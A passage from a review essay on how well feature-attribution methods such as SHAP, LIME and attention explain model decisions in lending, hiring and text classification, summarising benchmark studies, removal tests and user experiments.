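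The test is easy to pass. Even a method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would pass, because different weights would produce different noise. SHAP should also pass easily on a lender's model, because its values must add up to the difference between the score and the average score, which changes when the weights do.

### Finding a planted fault

A harder test is whether attributions can reveal that a model relies on something it shouldn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran such a test in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all the children in one age group and trained a network to estimate bone age. To check whether the network relied on the tag, they added it to other X-rays. They counted a network as faulty if this moved more than 85% of those X-rays into the tagged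 age group, and as clean if it moved fewer than 10%. They did the same with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and also planted a striped pattern and a blurred background.

Each attribution map received a score for how closely it resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A score of 1 means the two maps are identical, and unrelated images score close to 0. On tagged hand X-rays, the faulty network's maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method, so the attributions found the tag. But the clean network's maps scored between 0.46 and 0.61 on the same images, although that network ignored the tag. On the dog photographs, plain gradients scored 0.71 for the faulty network and 0.76 for the clean one. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted couldn't have known whether the network used it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

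The team also simulated an engineer who doesn't suspect the tag and only looks at images without it. They concluded that the attributions wouldn't reveal the fault to this engineer. The results support this less clearly than the paper suggests. On the untagged hand X-rays, maps from the faulty and clean networks did differ. Their similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods, which the team classes as weak. The engineer's difficulty is that they have no map from a clean network to compare with the faulty network's map.

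*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on their ability to reveal an unknown fault. Its outlook is more positive, and according to its subtitle, some explanations may be effective for this task.

These tests used images, and none of the four methods was SHAP. Tabular data is easier to check in one respect, because every feature has a name. A developer who sees "branch code" near the top of a list of attributions can question it without having suspected it beforehand. However, SHAP did poorly on the spurious-feature test by Bilodeau and colleagues, which included tabular data.

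### A test on credit models

The most relevant evidence for lending is also the most favourable. FinRegLab, an American non-profit research organisation, worked with researchers at Stanford to test commercial and open-source explanation tools on real credit bureau records. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. The researchers selected 3,000 credit card applicants whose predicted risk of default was above 10% and treated them as refused. Each tool had to name the four features most responsible for each refusal, because American refusal notices usually give four reasons.

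The study had no correct answers to compare with, so it used two substitutes. The neighbour test finds another applicant who closely matches the refused one on the four named features. If those features explain the refusal, the model should refuse the neighbour too. The perturbation test moves the four features in a favourable direction and measures how much the predicted risk falls. The table gives averages for the complex models, which had hundreds of features, and for a logistic regression with far fewer:

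| How the tool chose four features | Complex: neighbours approved | Complex: change in risk (points) | Logistic: neighbours approved | Logistic: change in risk (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, features that raised the risk most | 4% | −4 | 9% | −7 |
| LIME | 28% | +1 | 18% | −12 |
| At random | 33% | 0 | 27% | +1 |

On the complex models, this use of SHAP clearly beat random choice. It also beat a stricter benchmark, which replaced each named feature with the one most closely correlated with it. The stricter comparison matters because a feature that only correlates with the real cause could pass the neighbour test. LIME was barely better than chance on the complex models but did well on the logistic regression, where a linear approximation is a good fit.

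Part of the gap between SHAP and LIME comes from how the tools ranked the features. Two of the three LIME entries ranked features by absolute size, which mixes those that hurt the applicant with those that helped. The refused applicant in the lender example has −27.5 for income and +12.5 for a clean record, so a ranking by absolute size would list the clean record as the second reason for refusal. When tools ranked SHAP values this way, the share of approved neighbours rose from 4% to roughly 19%, so a lender can make good attributions misleading by sorting them badly.

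Blattner and colleagues also compared the lists with each other. For the complex models, two tools that both chose the features with the largest risk-raising SHAP values shared an average of 1.8 of their four features, compared with 2.4 for the logistic regression. Their report says that most disagreements between good tools on complex models disappear once related features count as one, but this depends on how the features are grouped. With 14 groups based on what the features describe, such as loan balance or credit limit, the overlap rose only to 2.25. It reached 3.1 with four broad groups based on the type of loan, but two lists can easily match on those groups while giving an applicant quite different reasons.

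These results seem to conflict with those of Bilodeau and colleagues because the two studies tested different things. Picking four features worth naming out of hundreds is easier than predicting which way the output will move when one of them changes. Even the best tool's four features fell far short of accounting for the refusals, since changing them brought only 15% of the refused applicants below the 10% threshold.

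### Reading attributions as facts about the world

Business researchers often want to know how a feature relates to an outcome in reality. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME. In 42% of them, the researchers drew conclusions about the data and not just the model, for example by inferring from a feature's positive SHAP values that it has a positive effect on the outcome. Another 15% were ambiguous.

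To test this practice, Ragodos and colleagues generated 100 data sets with between 3 and 100 independent features. A noiseless linear rule determined each outcome, so the conditions were close to ideal. The models they trained were 82% to 99% accurate. With more than 20 features, SHAP generally gave the correct sign less than half the time, and LIME about half the time.

SHAP's failure on signs follows mostly from its formula for linear models, which gives a feature the opposite sign to its weight when a person's value for that feature is below average. Because the features in this experiment are symmetric, even exact SHAP values for a perfect model would have the "wrong" sign about half the time. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the researchers' reading of SHAP, but it doesn't show that SHAP miscalculated anything.

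Ragodos and colleagues make the same point about the formula and suggest dividing each attribution by the distance of the feature's value from its average. They tried this on a simulation of 5,000 loan applicants with a known linear approval rule. The division raised the average rank correlation between the SHAP values and the true effects from near 0 to about 0.6.

One married applicant had a negative SHAP value for marriage, although being married helps applicants in the simulated rule. Distance from the average can't explain this error, because a married applicant is above the average on that feature, so it must come from the estimate or from what the neural network had learned. Marriage also made an applicant more likely to have a cosigner, and a network can misjudge the separate effects of two related features while still predicting well. When the team removed such links between features,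 the attributions matched the true effects better overall. A more accurate network also helped, but even with a nearly perfect one, some attributions had the wrong sign.

They advise using attributions to suggest hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses by other means. This seems right, and it also applies to a lender who wants to tell applicants what makes people default.

### Equally accurate models

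Many different models can predict about equally well, and *The Attribution Impossibility* found that even retraining one network can reorder most pairs of its features. The FinRegLab study compared different types of model on the same 3,000 applicants. When tools chose the features with the largest risk-raising SHAP values, their choices overlapped by 30% between a set of boosted trees and a large neural network, and by 16% between that network and the logistic regression. This overlap amounts to about one reason in four, which is more than chance would produce, since two random lists of four from hundreds of features would share almost nothing.

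Blattner and colleagues acknowledge that consistency across models isn't always desirable. If one model relies on income and another on repayment history, accurate attributions have to differ. A correct explanation of why one model refused a loan can be wrong for the lender's next model. But if the lender retrains its model every few months, an applicant whose file hasn't changed could be refused twice for different reasons. The applicant would reasonably conclude that neither explanation describes what is wrong with their finances.

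Ragodos and colleagues found that averaging the explanations of several accurate models brought them closer to the true relationships in the data. Averaging is useful for research but less suitable for a refusal letter, because the average may not describe the model that made the decision.

### Unequal quality between groups

An average can also hide poor explanations for some people. Suppose a surrogate model reproduces a lender's decisions for 98% of a majority group and 80% of a minority group that makes up a tenth of applicants. Its overall accuracy is 96%, but one in five minority applicants gets an explanation of a decision the lender didn't make.

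In their survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) say that explanation quality is systematically lower for demographic minorities. They cite a single paper from 2020 for this and don't say how large the gap is, so the claim needs better support. They trace unequal explanations partly to unbalanced data, which is plausible because a model trained on few people like the applicant may behave erratically on cases similar to theirs.

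They also propose that two people who are alike in every relevant respect should receive the same explanation, whatever their race or sex. This is a sensible demand on the lender but a confusing test of an attribution method. If the model penalises debt more heavily for one group, a faithful explanation has to show that difference, and giving both groups the same explanation would hide the discrimination.

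### When the provider and the recipient want different things

All the tests so far assume that whoever produces the attributions wants them to be accurate. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that this is often false where explanations matter most. Developers debugging their own model share a goal with whoever explains it to them, but a bank and a customer who suspects discrimination have conflicting goals, because the customer may use the explanation to challenge the bank.

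Bordt and colleagues start from the fact that a complex model has no uniquely correct local explanation. The bank chooses the method and its settings, and has a reason to prefer explanations that are hard to contest. Researchers have repeatedly shown that a provider can make attributions look harmless when the model is not. The customer sees only the result, and an outside examiner can at best check that the explanation is consistent with the decision. An examiner with enough access to do more would learn more by testing the model's decisions directly, which makes the explanation redundant. Bordt and colleagues conclude that anyone unwilling to give the bank this discretion should forbid black-box models and require interpretable ones.

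A regulator could prescribe the method, the comparison group and the value function instead of leaving these choices to the bank. This would reduce the bank's influence over the result and make two banks' explanations easier to compare. But the bank would still have a good deal of influence, because it would choose its features and pick one model from many that predict equally well.

The claim that explanations become redundant is easier to dispute. An examiner can't test every combination of features in a model with hundreds of them, and the FinRegLab results suggest that SHAP is good at picking out a few worth testing. The examiner would calculate the attributions and would have no reason to distort them. This reply doesn't refute the core of the argument, because it defends attributions only as a tool for examiners, not as explanations a bank sends to people it refuses.

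A bank also partly shares its customers' interest in accurate explanations of its model, because it loses money when it turns away people who would have repaid. They no longer share that interest when a customer wants evidence for a complaint.

### Where measured reliability is good

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, asked for which cases SHAP explanations are stable. Their measure takes a small neighbourhood N(x) around a case x and finds the largest change in the attributions φ relative to the change in the input:

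$$L(x) = \max_{x' \in N(x)} \frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

A low value means that similar people get similar explanations. Zhu and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model may be uncertain about a case: similar people had mixed outcomes, or the training data included too few similar people. SHAP explanations were more stable when similar people had consistent outcomes. When the data include too few similar people, they recommend giving no explanation and telling the person that the model lacks data.

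Together with the credit study, this suggests that SHAP does well when the user wants to know which few features raised one person's predicted risk under one fixed model, sorts the attributions by sign as well as size, and counts strongly related features as one. In these cases, the training data also contain many similar people, most of whom had the same outcome.

Many refused applicants don't meet the last condition. Someone who narrowly missed the threshold often resembles both people who repaid and people who defaulted, and Zhu and colleagues found SHAP least stable in such cases. They recommend a counterfactual explanation for these applicants instead, because a small change is more likely to reverse the decision.

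## Why attribution works poorly on unstructured text

Lenders, employers, insurers and public bodies also base decisions on letters, CVs, claims and case files, and explaining those decisions with attribution means treating pieces of text as features. Unlike the entry "late payment in the past year: −20 points" in a points table, the word "late" doesn't mean the same thing in every application. An applicant's letter might mention a late payment, a late shift or a late husband, or insist that the rent was never late.

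Unlike income, a word also has no obvious alternative value. The lender can ask what the score would be if a low income were high. The word "late" has no standard alternative, so most methods compare the text with a version that has a gap in its place.

### Choosing the pieces

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model might split "unpaid" in a letter into "un" and "paid", and a token-level explanation would give "paid" its own score, even though the letter mentions no one paying anything. Fragments can be informative, though. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (2024) reports high attributions for negative prefixes and suffixes when models classified the sentiment of single words, which makes sense because these fragments reverse the meaning of the rest of the word. The pattern disappeared when the task was to recognise negation.

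Developers often combine token attributions into larger units for readers. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds up the SHAP values of a word's tokens, which preserves the total, but its software also had to repair run-together words such as "tuesdayquoting". *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token attributions within each sentence. Adding and averaging can rank sentences differently. A sentence of 30 tokens with 0.1 each ranks above one of 4 tokens with 0.5 each if you add (3 against 2), but below it if you average (0.1 against 0.5).

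Calculating attributions for whole sentences from the start can give a third result. Suppose a model adds a point to a hardship claim only if one sentence contains both "medical" and "emergency" and another contains "documented". If the features are words, each of the three words gets a third of the point, so the first sentence gets two thirds in total. If the features are sentences, each sentence gets half.

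Smaller units also require more model runs. *The Query Channel* (2026) points out that splitting a text more finely multiplies the combinations to search, so with a fixed number of runs, very fine splitting may make accurate token attributions harder to recover.

### Sharing the credit for "not late"

Suppose a model scores references from landlords, and the part that matters is the phrase "not late":

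| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| "not" | 0 |
| "late" | −1 |
| "not late" | +1 |

If "not" comes first, it adds nothing and "late" then adds 1. If "late" comes first, it subtracts 1 and "not" then adds 2. The averages are +1 for "not" and 0 for "late".

The arithmetic is right, but a tenant who received these numbers would probably conclude that "not" is a favourable word and that "late" made no difference. By itself, "not" has no effect and "late" counts against the tenant. The score is good because of what the two words mean together. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from a film review, "Her acting never fails to impress", where methods that score single words give positive scores to both "never" and "fails".

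The lender's formula also includes an interaction, which adds 20 points for applicants with both a high income and a clean record. But each of these has a meaning, and a value to the lender, without the other, whereas the meaning of a text can come entirely from how its words combine.

*Shapley in Context* (2026) defends the use of Shapley values for financial text by arguing that they satisfy axioms about fairness and conceptual soundness. In its main use case, a language model outputs a measure of risk, and a manager wants to see which parts of the text the risk comes from. This use is reasonable because a manager who sees "not" highlighted can look at the document and find "late" next to it. But the axioms don't prevent the tenant's misreading, because the values +1 and 0 satisfy all of Shapley's axioms.

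### Scoring pairs and phrases

One remedy is to give the pair its own number. With two words, the interaction is the score of both together, minus what each scores alone, plus the score of the empty text:

$$I_{ij} = v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

For "not late" this is 1 − 0 − (−1) + 0 = 2. The explanation becomes −1 for "late", 0 for "not", and +2 for the pair, which add up to the score of +1. This shows that "late" counted against the tenant and that the combination more than reversed that effect. SHAP splits the +2 equally between the two words to get its figures.

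A text can contain too many groups of words to test each one. A letter of 500 words contains 124,750 pairs, about 21 million triples and about 255 billion groups of five. Kang and colleagues say that methods which list every interaction become impractical at around 20 features. Their method, SPEX, relies on the observation that only a few interactions usually matter. It chooses which words to mask using a pattern borrowed from error-correcting codes, and can handle about 1,000 features.

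Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) report in *ProxySPEX* that SPEX still needs about 20,000 runs of the model to find interactions among up to five of 100 features. Their method needs about a tenth as many. It trains a set of decision trees to imitate the language model on masked versions of the text, then extracts the interactions from the trees. Decision trees work well here because important large groups of features usually contain important smaller groups, a pattern that trees are good at finding.

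Both teams measured how well an explanation predicts the model's output when random words are missing. A perfect explanation scores 1, and one that does no better than always guessing the average output scores 0. Butler and colleagues report that SHAP scores below 0 on such tests. The negation example shows how SHAP can do so poorly. Adding up its values predicts 0, 1, 0 and 1 for the four rows of the table, where the model's actual outputs are 0, 0, −1 and 1, so SHAP scores 0. The best possible sum of separate word values scores 0.5. SHAP's poor result therefore comes partly from having to match the model's output exactly on the full and empty texts, and partly from treating the output as a sum of separate word values. ProxySPEX had an advantage of about 15% to 25% over a sparse linear regression, which does better than SHAP on this test.

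Interactions can also be more useful to a developer. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley heads away from the five people. The model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave its most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. Kang and colleagues admit that reviewing interactions by hand can be slow. A refusal letter listing dozens of overlapping word groups would help few applicants.

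Another remedy is to group words into phrases and give each phrase one number, as in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (2020). According to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), the method starts with the whole text and repeatedly splits it in two where the interaction is weakest, so "not late" should stay together until near the end. A 500-word letter has only 125,250 runs of consecutive words, far fewer than its possible groups of five words. But if the first paragraph says a payment was late and the last says that the bank has since admitted its mistake, no short phrase contains both.

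Grouping words doesn't always help. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (2022) compared several methods by removing the words they ranked highest and measuring the effect. Its own method, which groups words into clusters, averaged 62.8, but the 2020 phrase method averaged 54.7, slightly worse than LIME's 56.2 for single words. The value of these scores depends on whether removing words is a fair test.

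### Texts with holes in them

Deleting "late" from "I was late because my son was in hospital" leaves a sentence no one would write. Training on ordinary text doesn't prepare a model to respond sensibly to it. Altering tabular data can also produce impossible combinations, but with text nearly every deletion produces something odd.

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, showed that models can behave badly on such fragments. They repeatedly deleted the word with the lowest importance for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. One model had to answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a paragraph about Tesla. When the question had shrunk to the single word "did", the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence had risen from 78% to 91%. People scored 81 out of 100 on the full questions and 32 on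 shortened ones like this.

The importance scores were also unstable. In one question, deleting the single word ranked least important moved "advertisement" from most important to least important.

Some of this comes from the model itself. In a question about where the Broncos practised, the team's name barely affected the model's output, although people can't answer the question without it. A low attribution for "Broncos" is therefore correct, and a developer can use it to see that something is wrong with the model. Feng and colleagues then trained models to give less certain predictions on the shortened questions. After this training, the shortened questions averaged 5.0 words instead of 2.3, and accuracy on normal questions didn't suffer. This was an improvement, but the shortened questions still left out a lot.

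Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, explain why inputs unlike the training data are a problem for attributions in particular. Suppose a model learns the sentiment of single words, and the software "removes" a word by replacing it with a special mask token. Every attribution then compares the word's score with the mask's score. If the mask never appeared in training, the model learned nothing about it, and its score depends largely on factors such as the random values the model's weights started with. The attribution therefore depends partly on those factors too, but people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from the data.

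Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing the same words. Replacing the words with the mask token, or blocking the model from attending to them, reduced accuracy the least. On short film reviews, replacing them with zeros lowered one model's accuracy by up to 10 points more than using the mask token did. So two providers who remove the same word in different ways can get different attributions from the same model.

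Their solution is to train the model on texts with gaps from the start. Each training example appears twice, once complete and once with at least half of its words missing. Accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points on average, accuracy on texts with gaps rose by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of removal method made almost no difference. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if training covered the kind of change the attribution relies on. A lender can meet this requirement if it trains its own text classifier, but not if it rents a general-purpose model.

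### Removal tests and what they reward

The usual tests of text attributions also remove words. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, collected seven data sets in which people had marked the evidence for the right answer. They separated two qualities that are easy to confuse. An explanation is plausible if it agrees with what people marked, and faithful if the model relied on the words it highlights. For faithfulness, they proposed two measures:

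$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Here $m(x)_j$ is the probability the model assigns to its original answer j for the full text x, and r is the set of highlighted words. Comprehensiveness measures how far this probability falls when those words are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency measures how far it falls when only those words remain, so lower is better.

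Applied to the negation example, with scores in place of probabilities, the two measures disagree:

| Highlighted words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | 2 | 1 |
| "late" | 1 | 2 |
| "not late" | 1 | 0 |

Comprehensiveness is highest when the explanation selects only "not", because deleting that word leaves the damaging word "late" behind. Sufficiency is highest when it selects the full phrase, which is the real reason. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites a case of this kind of conflict in practice, where the explanations that did best on one removal test did worst on sufficiency.

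The tests also give models unfamiliar inputs, because removing words leaves gaps in the text. Hase and colleagues searched for the words whose removal most reduced a model's confidence in its answer. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the best comprehensiveness score was 73 points for ordinary models and 48 for models trained on texts with gaps. Much of the ordinary models' higher score may therefore come from their unfamiliarity with gaps. But the models trained on gaps may also have learned to rely less on any single word, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of unfamiliarity alone.

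The most quoted finding of "The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations" is that only one method, a search introduced in the paper, consistently beat random search. This is less damaging to the other methods than it sounds, because random search tries up to 1,000 random sets of words and keeps the set that scores best on the same measure used for grading. LIME doesn't optimise that measure, and it still won some comparisons on comprehensiveness.

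Planting a known fault avoids some of these difficulties. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) trained text classifiers to rely on particular words and checked whether four popular methods ranked those words highly. Some settings that earlier studies had dismissed did better than the recommended ones, so a developer looking for such shortcuts should first test several settings on a planted fault.

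Later researchers have tried to make removal less disruptive. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses another model to rewrite the important words instead of deleting them. Texts with erased or masked words were often unfamiliar to an instruction-tuned Gemma model, while the rewritten texts were not. The drawback is that the result depends on the replacement. Changing "late" to "early" tests a different effect from changing it to "unemployed".

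Another test, described in *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025), blanks out part of each token's internal representation depending on its attribution. Huang and Chan (2026) found a serious flaw in this test in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. Methods that gave higher attributions on average kept more of the text and scored better for that reason alone. On film reviews, random attributions kept about 80 words while six established methods kept between 8 and 21, so the random attributions beat all six on sufficiency. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) addresses a similar bias in comparisons between single tokens and longer spans by making every type of explanation remove the same number of tokens.

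### Attention as explanation

Modern language models calculate attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The weights are easy to display as highlighted words, and people may treat them as a ready-made explanation.

In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued against treating attention weights as explanations in "Attention is not Explanation". They found that the weights often disagreed with other measures of importance, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in "Attention is not not Explanation" that a model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so swapping in other weights for one prediction proves little. They added that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one means by the term.

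DeYoung and colleagues, who include Jain and Wallace, concluded that attention weights aren't faithful in general. They think this is likely because models mix information between words before applying the weights. In the landlord's reference, a high weight on "late" could apply to a representation that already includes information from "not". DeYoung and colleagues also cite work showing that developers can easily train a model to produce deceptive weights, which matters if a lender provides the explanation.

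Huang and Chan included raw attention in their corrected tests of a Llama and a Mistral model, each with seven or eight billion parameters. Attention beat random scores on sufficiency for both models, by about as much as the gradient-based methods did, but its average comprehensiveness was about the same as random. Attention weights seem to contain some information about what the model used, but too little to justify a refusal.

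### Language models that decide or advise

With a language model, the provider first has to choose which output to explain. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tests six ways of screening CVs with language models, including pass or fail, a grade, a score, a rubric and a choice between two candidates. For a pass-or-fail screen, the natural output to explain is the probability of the word "pass", and attribution then works much as it does for any other classifier.

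Attribution is harder when the model writes a whole answer. A common solution is to measure how likely the model would be to write the same answer if part of the prompt were missing. But if the answer is a refusal letter that begins with the applicant's name, deleting the name from the prompt makes that letter very unlikely. The name would get a large attribution even if it had no influence on the decision to refuse.

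*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) instead compares the new answer with the original using a similarity score. This has a different weakness. The score may not separate "we can offer you the loan" from "we can't offer you the loan" well, because the two sentences are nearly the same.

Naudot and colleagues also show that random variation in a model's answers breaks SHAP's guarantee that attributions add up to the correct total. Each combination of words appears in the calculation more than once, and its results cancel only if they are the same each time. Suppose "late" alone scores −1 the first time and −0.5 the second. The attributions could then be 0 for "late" and +0.75 for "not", which no longer add up to 1. Saving the first answer for each combination and reusing it restores the total, but doesn't make the explanation repeatable, because a new calculation could save different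 answers.

Having another language model judge every altered answer adds even more variation. *MaxShapley* (2025) divides credit among the sources behind an AI search result. To reduce the variation, it breaks the displayed answer into key points and has a model judge how well each source supports each point. It then calculates the Shapley values from those judgements with fixed arithmetic. This makes the values more stable, but a source can support an answer without having influenced it.

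Attribution on long text also takes a lot of computation. Even the simplest method, deleting one token at a time, takes 10,000 runs for a case file of 10,000 tokens. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) found a way to estimate all of these effects with a number of runs that depends on the required accuracy, not the length of the file. Halving the permitted error slightly more than doubles the number of runs, and they prove that no method with the same kind of access can do fundamentally better. Their guarantee assumes that the joint effects of many tokens shrink quickly, a pattern they found in a small Llama model.

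This method meaningfully reduces the computation needed, but deleting one token at a time gives different figures from SHAP. For "not late", deletion gives 2 for "not" and 1 for "late", which add up to 3 although the phrase's score is 1. The method also needs derivatives from inside the model, so an employer can't use it on a model available only through a company's website or programming interface. Attention weights and gradients have the same limitation.

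With closed models, one can only alter the prompt and observe the answer, or work from answers already collected. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) fits a surrogate model and uses whole sentences as units. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) produces token scores without unrestricted access to the model, and tests this on CVs sorted by GPT-4.1-nano. The method can also assign importance to race, gender and political orientation when the model saw only a summary of the CV. That may help an auditor look for unequal outcomes, but telling a candidate that the model used a fact it never received would be misleading.

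### How well token attribution does on current models

The best recent result is from *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which examined 60 cases where language models had failed on realistic benchmarks. In every case, two methods that pass the output backwards through the network, layer by layer, found tokens that, when changed, fixed the failure. The plain gradient found such tokens in 96.7% of cases. These results are impressive for debugging, where the developer already knows that the answer is wrong and can test each suspect token.

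Huang and Chan's results are more modest. Their own method, which combines gradients with attention, had the best average comprehensiveness on both models. On one model, that lead came entirely from a single data set of yes-or-no questions, and raw attention did slightly better on the other four. No method was clearly best on sufficiency, and most beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the text. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need the context or because the methods rank the top words in the wrong order.

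They also show a negative film review containing the phrase "very little positive". Their method highlighted the whole phrase, while other methods tended to pick out "positive" or a nearby word. So a method for single tokens can sometimes mark the right phrase, but the reader still has to work out that the words belong together.

### Varying facts instead of words

Some of these difficulties are avoidable. *Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open language models on loan decisions after turning each applicant's record into text. Changing the wording of the same facts, such as "age is 32" or "a 32-year-old", changed both the accuracy and the fairness of the decisions. In the default format, without worked examples in the prompt, none of the models beat a simple logistic regression. Newer models may do better, but a lender that already has the facts in a table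 gains little by turning them into text, and must then interpret attribution scores for words such as "is".

If a language model must read the file, the provider can still use facts as the features. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) calculates SHAP values for the features of financial records that language models classify. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) avoids deletion by varying candidates' attributes at random. It had a language model score every version and used a regression to estimate how much each attribute changed the score. The score fell by 0.7 points for a skill far from the one the job required and by 0.3 for a close substitute. Because the attributes varied independently, these figures are average causal effects on the model's score.

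These weights describe how the model treats candidates in general. To explain one rejection, an employer could change a single fact in that candidate's CV, such as by adding a missing certificate, and run the model again several times. The altered CV would still read like a CV, and the candidate could understand the resulting statement about the certificate.

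## Whether attributions help people understand and judge decisions

A job candidate can probably understand being told that a certificate is missing, but it is less clear what people make of a list of feature attributions. Researchers have tested this in many experiments, but the results are easy to confuse because the experiments measure different things. Someone can learn to predict a model's outputs without noticing when it's wrong, make better decisions just by following a good model more often, or feel well informed without deciding any better.

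*Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 107 papers that tested many kinds of explanations on users, using a search that ended in May 2025. Results were mixed for trust, understanding, error detection and performance. Trust was one of the most studied outcomes, but only a small share of the papers measured how well people did the task, and few checked whether people noticed wrong advice.

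### Predicting what the model will do

If an explanation conveys how a model works, people who have seen it should be better at predicting the model's outputs. Hase and Bansal tested this in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) with five kinds of explanation, on text and tabular data. They found a clear benefit in very few cases. LIME, an attribution method, clearly helped on tabular data but showed no clear benefit on text.

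Another test in the same study asked people to predict the output for an altered input, which is closer to what a refused applicant wants to know. A method based on typical cases clearly helped them do this, but LIME had no clear benefit. People's ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones would help them.

Technical training doesn't prevent people from misunderstanding attributions. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 more as they used SHAP and a tool for generalised additive models to look for common problems. Many over-trusted or misused the tools, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. The study had no comparison group without the tools, so it can't show that the tools made anyone's work worse. Participants also had trouble with the additive models, which are meant to be readable, so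 the problem wasn't specific to SHAP.

### Spotting the model's errors

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) tested whether SHAP helps people tell a model's correct alerts from its false ones. In the first experiment, 102 students on an introductory machine-learning course judged whether a model had correctly classified people as earning more than $50,000 a year. They judged ten cases twice, first with the person's five features and the model's confidence score, then with a SHAP chart as well. They were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% with it. A statistical test ruled out a difference of 5 percentage points or more.

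That is stronger evidence than a failure to find an effect, but SHAP could add little in this task because five features are easy to read without help and the students had answered before they saw the chart. A second experiment showed each case only once to avoid repeated judgements. Weerts and colleagues found no significant difference in performance across the two experiments, which had 159 participants in total.

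The students' written reflections suggest why. If a SHAP chart looked sensible, they took it as evidence that the prediction was right, and if it looked odd, they trusted the model's confidence score less. Judging a chart this way mostly tests whether the model agrees with the reader. In the lender's example, a low income has the same attribution of −27.5 whether or not the applicant would have repaid. Attributions are more useful for finding false inputs. If the lender's file wrongly lists a low income, a reviewer who sees −27.5 next to it has a good reason to ask for a payslip.

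Making the model itself more transparent isn't guaranteed to help either. Weerts and colleagues cite an experiment in which showing people a model's internal workings made them worse at detecting its mistakes on unusual cases.

A related worry is over-reliance, which means following a model's advice when it's wrong. Reinhard and colleagues cite studies in which people relied too heavily on AI recommendations when they had no explanation. But in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations can also cause over-reliance. They asked 200 people online to classify twelve cars as worth more or less than $15,000, with advice from an AI they had manipulated to be right only half the time. About half of the participants also saw SHAP explanations. On average, each participant changed one correct answer to a wrong one and corrected only 0.6 wrong answers.

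Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations encourage over-reliance by making the AI seem competent and responsible for the outcome, but their evidence is indirect. The correlation between seeing SHAP and abandoning correct answers was 0.105, which could easily be chance with 200 people. The conclusion rests instead on statistical links between participants' feelings and their behaviour, and the experiment didn't assign those feelings at random. Participants who found the AI more transparent were also more likely to adopt its advice, by almost the same amount whether it was right or wrong, which suggests that they relied on it more in general and weren't especially prone to accept bad advice.

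### Making better decisions

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and a reviewer working alone is right 70% of the time. Any explanation that persuades the reviewer to always follow the model will raise the reviewer's accuracy to 80%, even if it is nonsense. Comparing explained advice with no advice is even less informative, because most of the gain in accuracy may come from the advice.

Haag (2026) combined 33 studies in a meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. People who had an AI's predictions with explanations performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people who worked alone, but only 0.09 better than people who had the predictions without explanations. The second comparison included 7,706 participants. If performance follows a bell curve, a gain of 0.09 means that a typical person with explanations would do better than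 about 54% of people who had only the predictions, instead of 50%.

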